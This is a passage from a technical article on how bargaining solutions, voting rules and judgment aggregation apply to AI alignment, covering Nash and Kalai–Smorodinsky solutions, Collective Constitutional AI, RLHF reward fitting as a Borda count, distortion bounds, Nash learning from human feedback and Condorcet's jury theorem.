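In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced contraction independence with *individual monotonicity*, under which a party must not lose when new options appear that leave the other party's best possible result unchanged. Suppose the developer finds a fourth setup, T, worth 9 to group 1 and 3.5 to group 2. Group 1 can still get at most 12 and group 2 at most 5. But T has a product of 31.5, so Nash's solution moves from Q to T, and group 2 falls from 4 to 3.5 even though the only change was an added option.

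The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Without T, that is a lottery worth about 8.1 to group 1 and 3.4 to group 2, or 67% of each group's maximum. Adding T raises these values to about 8.7 and 3.6.

The *egalitarian solution*, which Ehud Kalai characterised in 1977, makes the smallest gain as large as possible, normally by making the gains equal. It satisfies a stronger monotonicity condition, under which new options never hurt anybody, but it is not scale invariant. Multiplying group 2's numbers by 10 changes the outcome from R to a lottery with a 94% chance of P. Using the solution therefore requires a way to compare the groups' gains.

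| Solution | If neither group has a fallback | If group 2 can get 3 alone | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Q: 7 and 4 | R: 5 and 5 | Monotonicity |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 21% P, 79% Q: 8.1 and 3.4 | 58% Q, 42% R: 6.2 and 4.4 | Contraction independence |
| Egalitarian | R: 5 and 5 | R: 5 and 5 | Scale invariance |

### Rewarding a strong fallback

The third column of the table shows the main objection to bargaining as a standard of fairness. Suppose group 2 could secure a utility of 3 by running a model of its own. It would refuse P, which gives it only 1. Q now has a product of 7 × 1 = 7 and R has 5 × 2 = 10, so Nash's solution moves from Q to R. Group 1 loses 2 units even though each setup is worth the same to each group as before.

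The philosopher Richard Braithwaite analyzed a case like this in 1955. Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet, and each can hear the other. The worst outcome for Luke is both playing at once, but Matthew likes silence even less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* compares three solutions, all of which give Matthew more of the playing time. Nash's solution gives him 13/14 of it.

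Risk aversion is also a disadvantage. In an example by Kıbrıs, the European Union and a country that wants to join negotiate over a tariff, which the country wants to be high. If both are equally willing to take risks, Nash's solution is a tariff of 50%. If the country is more averse to risk, the tariff falls to 33% under Nash's solution and 38% under Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

John Rawls rejected bargaining solutions for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* quotes his remark that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly a principle of fairness". Contractualists, who justify rules by what people could agree to, can reply that the parties need a fair baseline before they bargain. David Gauthier, for example, argued that the baseline must exclude anything people have gained by making others worse off. This answers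 the complaint about threats, but much of the moral argument then takes place before any bargaining, and the bargaining axioms don't determine which baseline is fair.

### A baseline for one shared AI

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the disagreement point as a fallback that a system's designer has to specify but usually leaves implicit. An AI that behaves the same way towards everyone has several possible disagreement points, and none of them is neutral.

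If the baseline is no assistant, people with few other sources of advice bargain from the weakest position, because they have the most to lose. A baseline of separate assistants favours groups with the money and engineers to build one. If the baseline is the assistant's present behaviour, the developer's earlier choices become a standard that nobody bargained over.

Of the baselines so far, a coin toss to decide which group chooses the setup gives group 1 its best result, even though the toss may look fairer, because group 1 has more to gain than group 2 from getting its way. Group 1 would choose P and group 2 would choose R, so the toss is worth 8.5 to group 1 and 3 to group 2. Group 1 would then refuse both Q and R as certain outcomes. Nash's solution becomes a lottery with a 32% chance of P and a 68% chance of Q, worth about 8.6 to group 1 and 3.05 to group 2.

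Users cannot stop a developer from releasing a model, so any such bargain is hypothetical. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that has a language model list everyone involved and the possible ways to handle the situation, then simulate a negotiation between rational people seeking mutual benefit. Unless someone specifies what happens if the talks fail, the model has to supply a fallback, and its answer may depend on which one it picks.

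### Requiring everyone's consent

Unanimity can also serve as a decision rule, under which a group does nothing new unless all its members agree. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared it with other rules by adding up two costs. The first is the cost to a member of decisions that others impose, which falls as the required majority rises and reaches zero at unanimity. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises with the required majority, and steeply near unanimity, because each remaining holdout can demand concessions. The best rule minimises the sum and can differ from one kind of decision to another. A simple majority has no special status in this argument.

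The difficulty of reaching agreement is the main problem for large groups. If each of 100 people independently has a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that they all accept it is only 37%, and with a million people it is practically zero.

The political scientist Douglas Rae proposed a separate argument for simple majority, which Michael Taylor proved in 1969. The *Rae–Taylor theorem* concerns someone who must choose a voting rule without knowing which proposals will come up or which side they will be on. If they think it equally bad for a proposal they oppose to pass and for one they support to fail, simple majority gives them the best chance of getting their way. On any vote, it puts at least as many people on the winning side as any other rule, so it also does best on average. In a committee of five whose members vote independently and at random, each member agrees with the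 result 69% of the time under majority rule and 53% of the time if proposals need unanimous support.

The theorem assumes that the two errors are equally bad. If an unwanted change does three times as much harm as a missed improvement, the same reasoning supports a threshold of 75%. The theorem also assumes that everybody is equally likely to be outvoted, which is false when there is a permanent minority.

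Buchanan and Tullock thought that people could agree unanimously on a rule that did not itself require unanimity, because they choose the rule before they know how it will affect them. Rawls went further and imagined people behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides everything specific about them. They all reason alike, so one person's choice stands for everybody's and nobody can exploit a stronger fallback. The philosopher Gerald Gaus objected that this leaves out the disagreement it is supposed to resolve. In his view, people who resemble real ones will agree only that each of several possible contracts is better than none.

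A developer could ask users to choose a rule for contested questions before they see the questions. That would help with new topics, but members of a small religion already know that they will usually be in the minority.

### Vetoes and the status quo

Under unanimity, a single objection is enough to keep the existing policy in place. The original 100 users do not all agree on how to rank any two replies, so an assistant that now gives verdicts would keep giving them, even though 60 users like that reply least. An assistant that started by declining would likewise keep declining. The status quo is in effect the disagreement point, and the users who like it have the strongest bargaining position. A right over a private matter is also a veto, but it protects a particular person rather than the existing policy.

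The economist Hervé Moulin proposed a middle way in 1981, in which groups get vetoes in proportion to their size and no option has the advantage of being there first. As Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, define it, a group of k people out of n, choosing among m alternatives, can veto

⌈mk/n⌉ − 1

of them, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A group blocks an alternative if it can veto everything except a set of alternatives that all its members like better. Moulin proved that at least one alternative always survives.

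With three replies, the formula gives one veto to the 40 users who want a verdict, one to the 35 who want the assistant to decline, and none to the remaining 25. The 40 veto declining and the 35 veto the verdict, which leaves only the reply that sets out both sides. In the earlier example where 60 people rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A, only B survives, although a majority prefers A. Ianovski and Kondratev think the right choice there depends on the context. A is better if the group is electing a president, because a president whom 60% oppose will struggle to govern. B is better if the group is choosing a meeting time, because 40% couldn't attend at A.

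Proportional vetoes often leave several options. Ianovski and Kondratev prove that if a very large electorate ranks a few alternatives at random, half of them survive on average, so the group needs another rule to choose among those left. Vetoes are also vulnerable to duplicates. Suppose a shortlist contains 19 wordings of the verdict and one reply that sets out both sides. The 60 users who prefer the two-sided reply can veto only 11 of the 20 replies, so they cannot remove every wording of the verdict. The other 40 can veto seven replies and need only one veto to remove the two-sided reply. A minority that wrote the shortlist could therefore secure the verdict it prefers.

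### A constitution approved across groups

Huang, Liao and colleagues from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting the public write a model's principles (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region but screened for some familiarity with generative AI. On Polis, an online platform for large-scale discussion, participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted to agree, disagree or pass on one another's proposals. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and off-topic entries.

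An algorithm sorted the participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then scored each statement s by its *group-aware consensus*:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

Each factor is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 50% in the smaller scores 0.475 and ranks below one with 70% in each, which scores 0.49, even though more people support the first. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which a statement could reach only with at least 72.3% support in both groups, so each group had something close to a veto.

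The formula resembles Nash's solution with the disagreement point set at zero approval. If one group agreed with every statement half as often, the ranking would stay the same, just as rescaling one party's utilities leaves Nash's solution unchanged. But a vote to agree does not measure how much someone cares, and zero approval is not what a group would get if there were no constitution. Scoring each statement separately also rules out trades in which a group accepts a principle it dislikes in return for one it badly wants. Scores also fall as the number of groups rises, so a statement with 85% support in every group scores about 0.72 with two groups but 0.44 with five.

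*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. That is partly right. The product protects the smaller of the two groups, but not a minority within either group or a minority too small for the algorithm to separate out.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public one emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more. The two models scored almost equally on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Its answers to opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, probably because it declined such questions more often. None of the tests directly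 measured whether the models followed their constitutions, and the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

### Equal approval from opposing sides

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed *maximum equal approval* as a standard for individual answers to controversial questions. The same percentage of people on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their view, and that percentage should be as high as possible. This is the egalitarian bargaining solution with approval in place of utility. It treats the two sides' approval as comparable and gives both sides equal weight, whatever their size.

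*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, including abortion and gun control. The researchers took 200 questions from Reddit posts and generated eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of different models. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three, of which one argued for one side, one argued for the other, and one gave a paragraph to each. Participants rated answers on a five-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings to scores from 0 to 1.

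| Type of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other type did so on more than 15%. On these averages it also has the highest sum and product, so the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules give the same result. People's approval fell surprisingly little when an answer also included the other side. However, the approval was mild, since a score of 0.68 is slightly below "agree" on the original scale.

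On some issues, participants approved of a balanced answer much less than one that took their side. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower on abortion, and liberals' was 14% lower on police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute the largest drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

Somebody must therefore decide which questions have two legitimate sides. Stray and colleagues chose disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and excluded factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers can only approximate neutrality, and considers ways to approximate it in single answers, across a whole system, and across a range of competing systems.

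Requiring equal approval also gives each side a reason to rate answers harshly. If one side gave low ratings to every answer that mentioned its opponents' arguments, the point of equal approval would move towards answers that this side prefers. The participants in the study had little reason to do this, but organised groups would have a reason to if they knew that a developer was using their ratings to train a model.

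## How language-model training combines its raters' preferences

Training a model on people's ratings applies a voting rule, though developers rarely choose one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines raters' preferences mostly when the developer fits the reward model, which gives each answer one score however much the raters disagree.

### How reward fitting becomes a Borda count

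The standard formula for predicting raters' choices from differences in reward is known as the *Bradley–Terry model*. Fitting it means finding the scores r that make the observed choices as probable as possible. Suppose the developer has unlimited data, compares all pairs equally often and may give each answer any score. The fitted scores then rank the answers in Borda order. Halpern and colleagues give a proof that runs roughly as follows:

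1. Define an answer's average win rate as the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn answer, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. This is its Borda score on a different scale.
2. If the scores predict a lower average win rate for y than the data show, raising y's score improves the fit. If they predict a higher one, lowering it does. At the best fit, the predicted and actual average win rates are therefore equal for every answer.
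3. All answers face the same opponents, so a higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate. By step 2, it also means a higher actual one.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equality in step 2 to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rate players in tournaments.

In the earlier example, 60 people rank the answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Fitting a reward model to their choices gives these scores, with C's set to zero:

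| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average against the others | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The reward model gives B the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A. It predicts that only 42% prefer A to B. Raising A's score would correct this error, but it would also increase the model's estimate of how many prefer A to C, which is already too high at 78% instead of 60%.

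The next step can magnify a small lead. If training reaches its optimum, the final probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times e^(β·r). The less the developer penalises drift from the original model, the larger β is. If the three answers start out equally likely and β = 1, the trained model gives B 51% of the time and A 38%. With β = 10, it gives B 96% of the time.

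Whether this is a fault depends on which side one takes in the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet. Borda-style scoring favours answers that do reasonably well against all the alternatives. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for compromise, while critics of the Borda count would call the same answers bland.

### Majority verdicts and single labels

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's verdict, treating the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that reward fitting then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so discarding the minority labels reverses the result and puts A first.

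In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF satisfies majority principles under mild conditions, which they offer as an explanation for why it works so well in practice. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, their result is that if only one person labels each comparison, RLHF agrees with pairwise majorities and chooses the Condorcet winner.

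This condition helps because, if each pair has one label, that label is also the majority verdict, so the Borda and Copeland rankings coincide. But one person's label may not match the majority view in the population. Suppose a randomly chosen person labels each of the three pairs in the example. A is the Condorcet winner among the 100 people, but it wins both its comparisons in the labels only 36% of the time. B wins both of its own 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. The result is a good defence of RLHF where raters mostly agree, but it is weak for contested questions.

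### Near-duplicate answers

Under the Borda count, adding a near-copy of one option, called a clone, can change which option wins, and language models often produce clones by rewording the same answer. Suppose 25 of the 100 people switch B and C in their rankings, so that only 75% prefer B to C. A now leads with an average win rate of 60% to B's 57.5%. If the developer adds a second wording of C that people like about as much as the first, A stays at 60%, but B rises to about 63% because about 75% of people also prefer it to the new wording. B now leads, even though nobody has changed their preference between A and B.

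In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of an answer hardly changes any of the rewards. They prove that standard reward fitting lacks this property and propose a weighted version that has it. The weighted version represents each answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together, and weights the answer by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. A new copy takes most of its weight from the original, so their combined weight is about the same as the original's was alone.

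One experiment used the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard fitting gave the highest average reward to descriptions of romance on the original data, but to descriptions of art after the researchers added near-copies. When the fitting weighted answers by their similarity to one another, the rewards barely changed. The experiment shows that near-copies can change which answers get the highest reward, but not how often this happens with human raters and ordinary data. The weighting also requires someone to decide how to measure similarity and when two answers are close enough to count as one.

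### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda count always satisfies the Pareto principle, but a real reward model may not. The model calculates all its scores from the same set of parameters, which lets it score answers nobody has rated but means that each answer's score can't be set independently. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that this restriction can make the model reverse a preference that every rater shares.

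Suppose the reward for an answer must be a weighted sum of its detail and warmth. Of 100 users, 60 value the two equally, while the other 40 dislike detail and don't care about warmth. All 100 compare three answers.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The groups disagree about every pair. If each user always picks the answer they value more, the best-fitting reward is about 0.27 × detail, with no weight on warmth. Adding a near-copy of each answer hardly changes the fit if the copies are close enough to the originals. If the copy of c has very slightly less detail than c and gains slightly more in warmth than it loses in detail, both groups prefer it to c. But its reward is lower, because the reward depends only on detail.

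The fitted reward contradicts the unanimous preference because that preference concerns a tiny difference, while the many disputed comparisons involve large differences and dominate the fit. A larger model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the same failure can occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. They construct the data to make each type of model fail, so the theorems do not establish how often large reward models fail in this way.

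Thousands of raters will seldom all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. An answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could then earn the higher reward.

One possible repair, from Ge and colleagues, replaces reward fitting with an adapted voting rule. Another, from Hollender and Kraiczy, keeps the fitting and changes the data. They prove that, under further assumptions, a weighted-sum reward respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and involve differences of equal size. Even then, it may contradict a majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violated unanimous and majority preferences less often than standard fitting on synthetic and real data. The algorithm works only for weighted-sum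 rewards, and extending it to other kinds is an open problem.

### What comparisons hide

Even a perfect fit to the raters' choices would not show which answer benefits them most. Suppose 32 of 100 raters value answer A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 68 value B at 0.1 and A at 0. They choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with each difference in utility multiplied by η, which sets how sharply choices respond to utility. With η = 10, the 32 almost always pick A, and the 68 pick B 73% of the time. A wins about half of all comparisons, so the two answers look equally good, although A produces a total utility of 32 and B produces 6.8.

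Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so the 32 raters can't choose their favourite answer ten times as often as the 68, even though they care ten times as much. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average rewards for every possible pair of raters, even with unlimited data on two raters and two answers.

Part of the problem is that developers usually pool the comparisons without recording who made them. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each rater, kept together, can be enough to work out how preferences are distributed, if those preferences have a simple enough structure. The time a rater takes to decide can also indicate how strong their preference is. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that a developer has estimated each person's preferences separately. The developer can then combine them by an explicit rule, such as maximising total welfare while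 limiting how much any person or group may lose.

### How much welfare training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost because of this missing information. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A method with a distortion of 5 may deliver only a fifth of the best achievable average utility.

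They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula with sharpness η. Let s be the chance that a rater with the strongest possible preference picks their favourite. If each rater compares only one pair and there are many answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

η / (4s − 2),

which is about η/2 when η is large. With no penalty for drift, the distortion of reward fitting is at most the square of this number. For large η, it is also at least about η, or twice the best possible guarantee.

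| η | s | Best guarantee any method can give | Upper limit for reward fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5 | 25 |

Noise in raters' choices is useful because people are less certain about small differences than large ones, so the frequency of their choices reflects how much they care. If they always picked the answer they liked better, however slightly, the Borda count's distortion would be infinite. How serious the problem is therefore depends heavily on η, which these theorems treat as given.

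The results are much worse once the developer limits how far the model may drift from the original. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of reward fitting can then grow exponentially with η. In their example, raters nearly always compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, which almost everyone prefers. The original model hardly ever gives c, so under this limit training in practice has to choose between a and b, which raters have rarely compared with each other.

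Suppose η = 10 and two users in 10,000 value answer b at 1 and answers a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Those two users are enough to make b beat c slightly more often than a beats c. If comparisons with c sufficiently outnumber those between a and b, b gets a higher reward than a, although b's average utility is 1/500 of a's.

This requires raters to see c tens of thousands of times as often as a or b, so it is more a warning about badly matched data than a forecast. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply to the exponential result by analysing RLHF with reward clipping, which caps the scores. They call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the title. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

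The same fitting method produces leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could be far less useful on average than one below it. The fitted ranking can also depend heavily on which pairs people see, which concerns them because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### Nash learning from human feedback

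*Nash learning from human feedback*, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, trains a model to predict what share of people would prefer one answer to another, instead of giving each answer a score. Two language models then play a game in which the goal is to produce answers that people prefer to the opponent's. Training aims for an equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing its *policy*, the probabilities with which it gives each answer.

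For a single prompt with no penalty for drift, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery. In the 60/40 example, the model always gives A, the Condorcet winner, whereas RLHF favours B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a similar case, in which Borda overrides a majority's first choice, and calls the result counterintuitive. In the cycle among the 100 users, a model trained by Nash learning would choose randomly among all three replies.

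Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee under their assumptions. The argument is short:

1. At equilibrium, people prefer the model's answers at least half the time against any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility.
2. The probability that a rater prefers x to y is at most ½ + (η/4)·u(x) − (s − ½)·u(y), because the Bradley–Terry curve never rises above this expression when utilities lie between 0 and 1.
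3. Let U be the average utility of the model's policy and U* that of the best one. Averaging step 2 over all raters and answers gives ½ ≤ ½ + (η/4)·U − (s − ½)·U*. Rearranging, U*/U is at most η/(4s − 2).

The guarantee still holds when training limits how far the policy can drift from the starting model, provided the policy is compared with the best one within the same limit. It also holds regardless of which pairs the raters see, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. This is an advantage over reward fitting.

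A guarantee of half η can still be poor. If 31 users in the example with η = 10 care strongly about A and 69 care mildly about B, B wins just over half of the comparisons, so Nash learning always gives B and delivers less than a quarter of the achievable utility. Reward fitting with no limit on drift would do the same. Nash learning is also less robust to near-duplicates than its link to maximal lotteries suggests. Exact copies don't change the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that approximate copies can, however close they are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the work connecting such methods with social choice is not yet settled practice.

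### Cycles among many answers

If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that such cycles become almost certain under random preferences. With n answers and at least three raters, the probability of a cycle is at least

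1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes this as an effect of a growing pool of annotators, but n is the number of answers. Three raters are enough.

When people rank answers at random, a cycle becomes more likely as the number of answers grows. For a very large group ranking three answers, the chance is about 8.8%. A hundred answers contain 33 non-overlapping sets of three, each with an independent chance of a cycle, so the probability that none of them has one is less than 5%.

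The theorem also covers a model in which some answers are more popular than others, but only if their popularity stays within fixed limits as answers are added. Real answers include many that nearly everyone would reject, and real electorates produce far fewer cycles than random models predict. A cycle may also be harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. A reward model could still rank the fourth answer first, even if it got the order of the other three wrong.

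A reward model that distinguishes between more answers can reveal more cycles. If it can't distinguish between two answers, it must give them the same score, which loses information but may hide a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* tests this on three sets of real preference data, including ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi. As the representation of the answers became more detailed, the reward model lost less information, but the error from forcing people's preferences onto one scale grew. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

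Liu and colleagues conclude that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences that RLHF would suppress. They prove that, if there are no ties and the penalty for drift is negligible, Nash learning produces a mixture of answers exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Under their random models, a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as answers are added, though more slowly than cycles become likely. With three raters and n answers, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

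That conclusion depends on the randomness. If answers to a contested question resemble candidates in an election, there will usually be a Condorcet winner, and Nash learning will then give that answer every time, even if 49% of people prefer another. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model would keep some of that model's variety, but this might not match what people want.

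## Combining judgments and beliefs

Raters can disagree about an answer because they want different things or because they believe different things. Two raters may both want safe medical advice and still choose opposite answers because one of them is wrong about a drug. The rules described so far treat both kinds of disagreement alike. But beliefs, unlike tastes, can be factually wrong, so a group can also ask which way of combining beliefs is most likely to get the facts right.

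### Linked questions

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant broke a contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain action and the defendant did it.

| | Contract forbade it | Defendant did it | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for liability while a majority also rejects liability. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986, and philosophers call the general version the *discursive dilemma*. Condorcet's cycle has the same structure if we treat each comparison between two options as a separate question.

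Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their theorem, no rule meets these four conditions if the questions include two independent statements and a third that combines them with "and", "or" or "if":

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of consistent and complete individual judgments.
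- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are consistent, and it accepts either each statement or its negation.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which opinions.
- Systematicity: whether the group accepts a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The example of the three judges proves the theorem for a group of three. Two of them accept that the contract forbade the action, two that the defendant did it, and two that the defendant is not liable. Anonymity and systematicity require the court to treat these three statements alike. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it must hold that the defendant is liable although neither condition is met, which is also a contradiction. Similar profiles exist for larger groups. Arrow's theorem for strict rankings is a special case of a more general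 theorem of this kind.

A *premise-based* procedure takes a majority vote on each condition and deduces the verdict, which here makes the defendant liable. It gives up systematicity, because the verdict no longer depends on how many judges accept it. The court can even find a defendant liable when no judge does. If there are three conditions and each judge rejects a different one, every condition passes by two votes to one. Judges can also gain by misreporting their views. In the table, judge 3 can prevent a finding of liability by falsely denying that the contract forbade the action.

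Under a *conclusion-based* procedure, the court votes only on liability, and the defendant wins. This procedure gives up completeness, since the court has no collective view of either condition and so cannot give reasons for its verdict.

A *distance-based* procedure chooses the consistent set of judgments that has the fewest total disagreements with the judges' own. For rankings, this is Kemeny's rule. The procedure too gives up systematicity. In the table, each judge's opinions have four disagreements with those of the other two, and answering "no" to everything has five, so the three judges' opinions tie. Listing the questions differently can change the result. Adding a column that merely restates the verdict, such as "the defendant owes damages", leaves only the opinions of judges 2 and 3 in the tie, and both reject liability.

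The group can also avoid contradictions by requiring larger majorities, just as it can avoid cycles of preferences. If every contradiction among the statements can be traced to k or fewer of them, requiring more than (k − 1)/k support for each statement is enough. For the court, k is three, so the judges would have to be unanimous and would decide nothing. In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, every principle had at least 72.3% estimated support in both opinion groups. This is above 2/3 but below 3/4, so it rules out a contradiction among any three principles but not among four.

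If the court mainly wants true verdicts, the best procedure depends on what the judges are good at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that premise-based voting roughly does better if they are competent mainly on the premises, and conclusion-based voting if they are competent mainly on the conclusion. The kind of case matters too. Suppose each judge is right about each condition 70% of the time, independently, and deduces the verdict from those judgments. The chance of a correct verdict is then as follows.

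| True situation | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 61% | 49% |
| Only one holds | 83% | 89% |
| Neither holds | 95% | 98% |

With these judges, premise-based voting is better at catching defendants who are liable, and conclusion-based voting is better at clearing those who are not.

### Majorities as a guide to truth

Condorcet's *jury theorem*, from the same 1785 essay as the cycle, concerns a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. If each voter is right with the same probability p, greater than ½, and their votes are independent, a majority of an odd number n of voters is right with probability

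Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. This probability rises with n and approaches certainty. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, it is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% of the time, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
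| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 64.2% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 75% |

The second column of percentages shows that if voters do worse than a coin toss, adding more of them makes the majority almost certainly wrong.

In the last column, all the voters rely on the same evidence, which is misleading in one case out of four. Each voter is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading, or 60% on average. A very large group gets the answer right only when the evidence is sound, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75%. Secret ballots do not remove this limit, because voters who never talk to one another may still get their evidence from the same newspaper.

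The theorem's two assumptions are hard to defend together. Votes may be independent once we hold the shared evidence fixed, but when that evidence is misleading, voters usually do worse than chance. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a more modest theorem that allows for this. It assumes that voters' accuracy is at least as likely to be above ½ by any given amount as below ½ by the same amount. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their accuracy generally levels off short of certainty.

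Voters also differ in competence. If voters are independent and the group knows each one's probability p of being right, the best rule weights each vote in proportion to log(p/(1 − p)). Someone who is right 90% of the time then counts as much as about 5.4 people who are right 60% of the time, so a panel of one such expert and five such amateurs should always follow the expert.

Even voters who all want the truth may have a reason to vote against their own judgment. A juror on a panel of nine may believe the defendant is guilty but reason that her own vote matters only if the others split 4–4. In that case, four competent colleagues think the defendant is innocent, which might be reason enough to acquit. If all nine jurors reasoned this way, they would acquit a defendant they all thought guilty. That outcome is not stable, however, because the reasoning assumes that the others vote sincerely.

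All this assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. There is a correct answer to whether a drug is safe, but there may not be one to whether an assistant should give its own verdict on a moral controversy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theorems do not require objective moral truths, because a society's existing conventions could settle the matter. Sometimes the question is ambiguous. "Which reply is best?" might mean the reply that would satisfy most users, which is a question of fact, or the one that is morally right. Even if moral questions have true answers, nobody can check voters' judgments against them to confirm that voters do better than chance. Although a large majority on a moral question is good evidence of what people think, it is much weaker evidence that they are right.

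### Panels of language models

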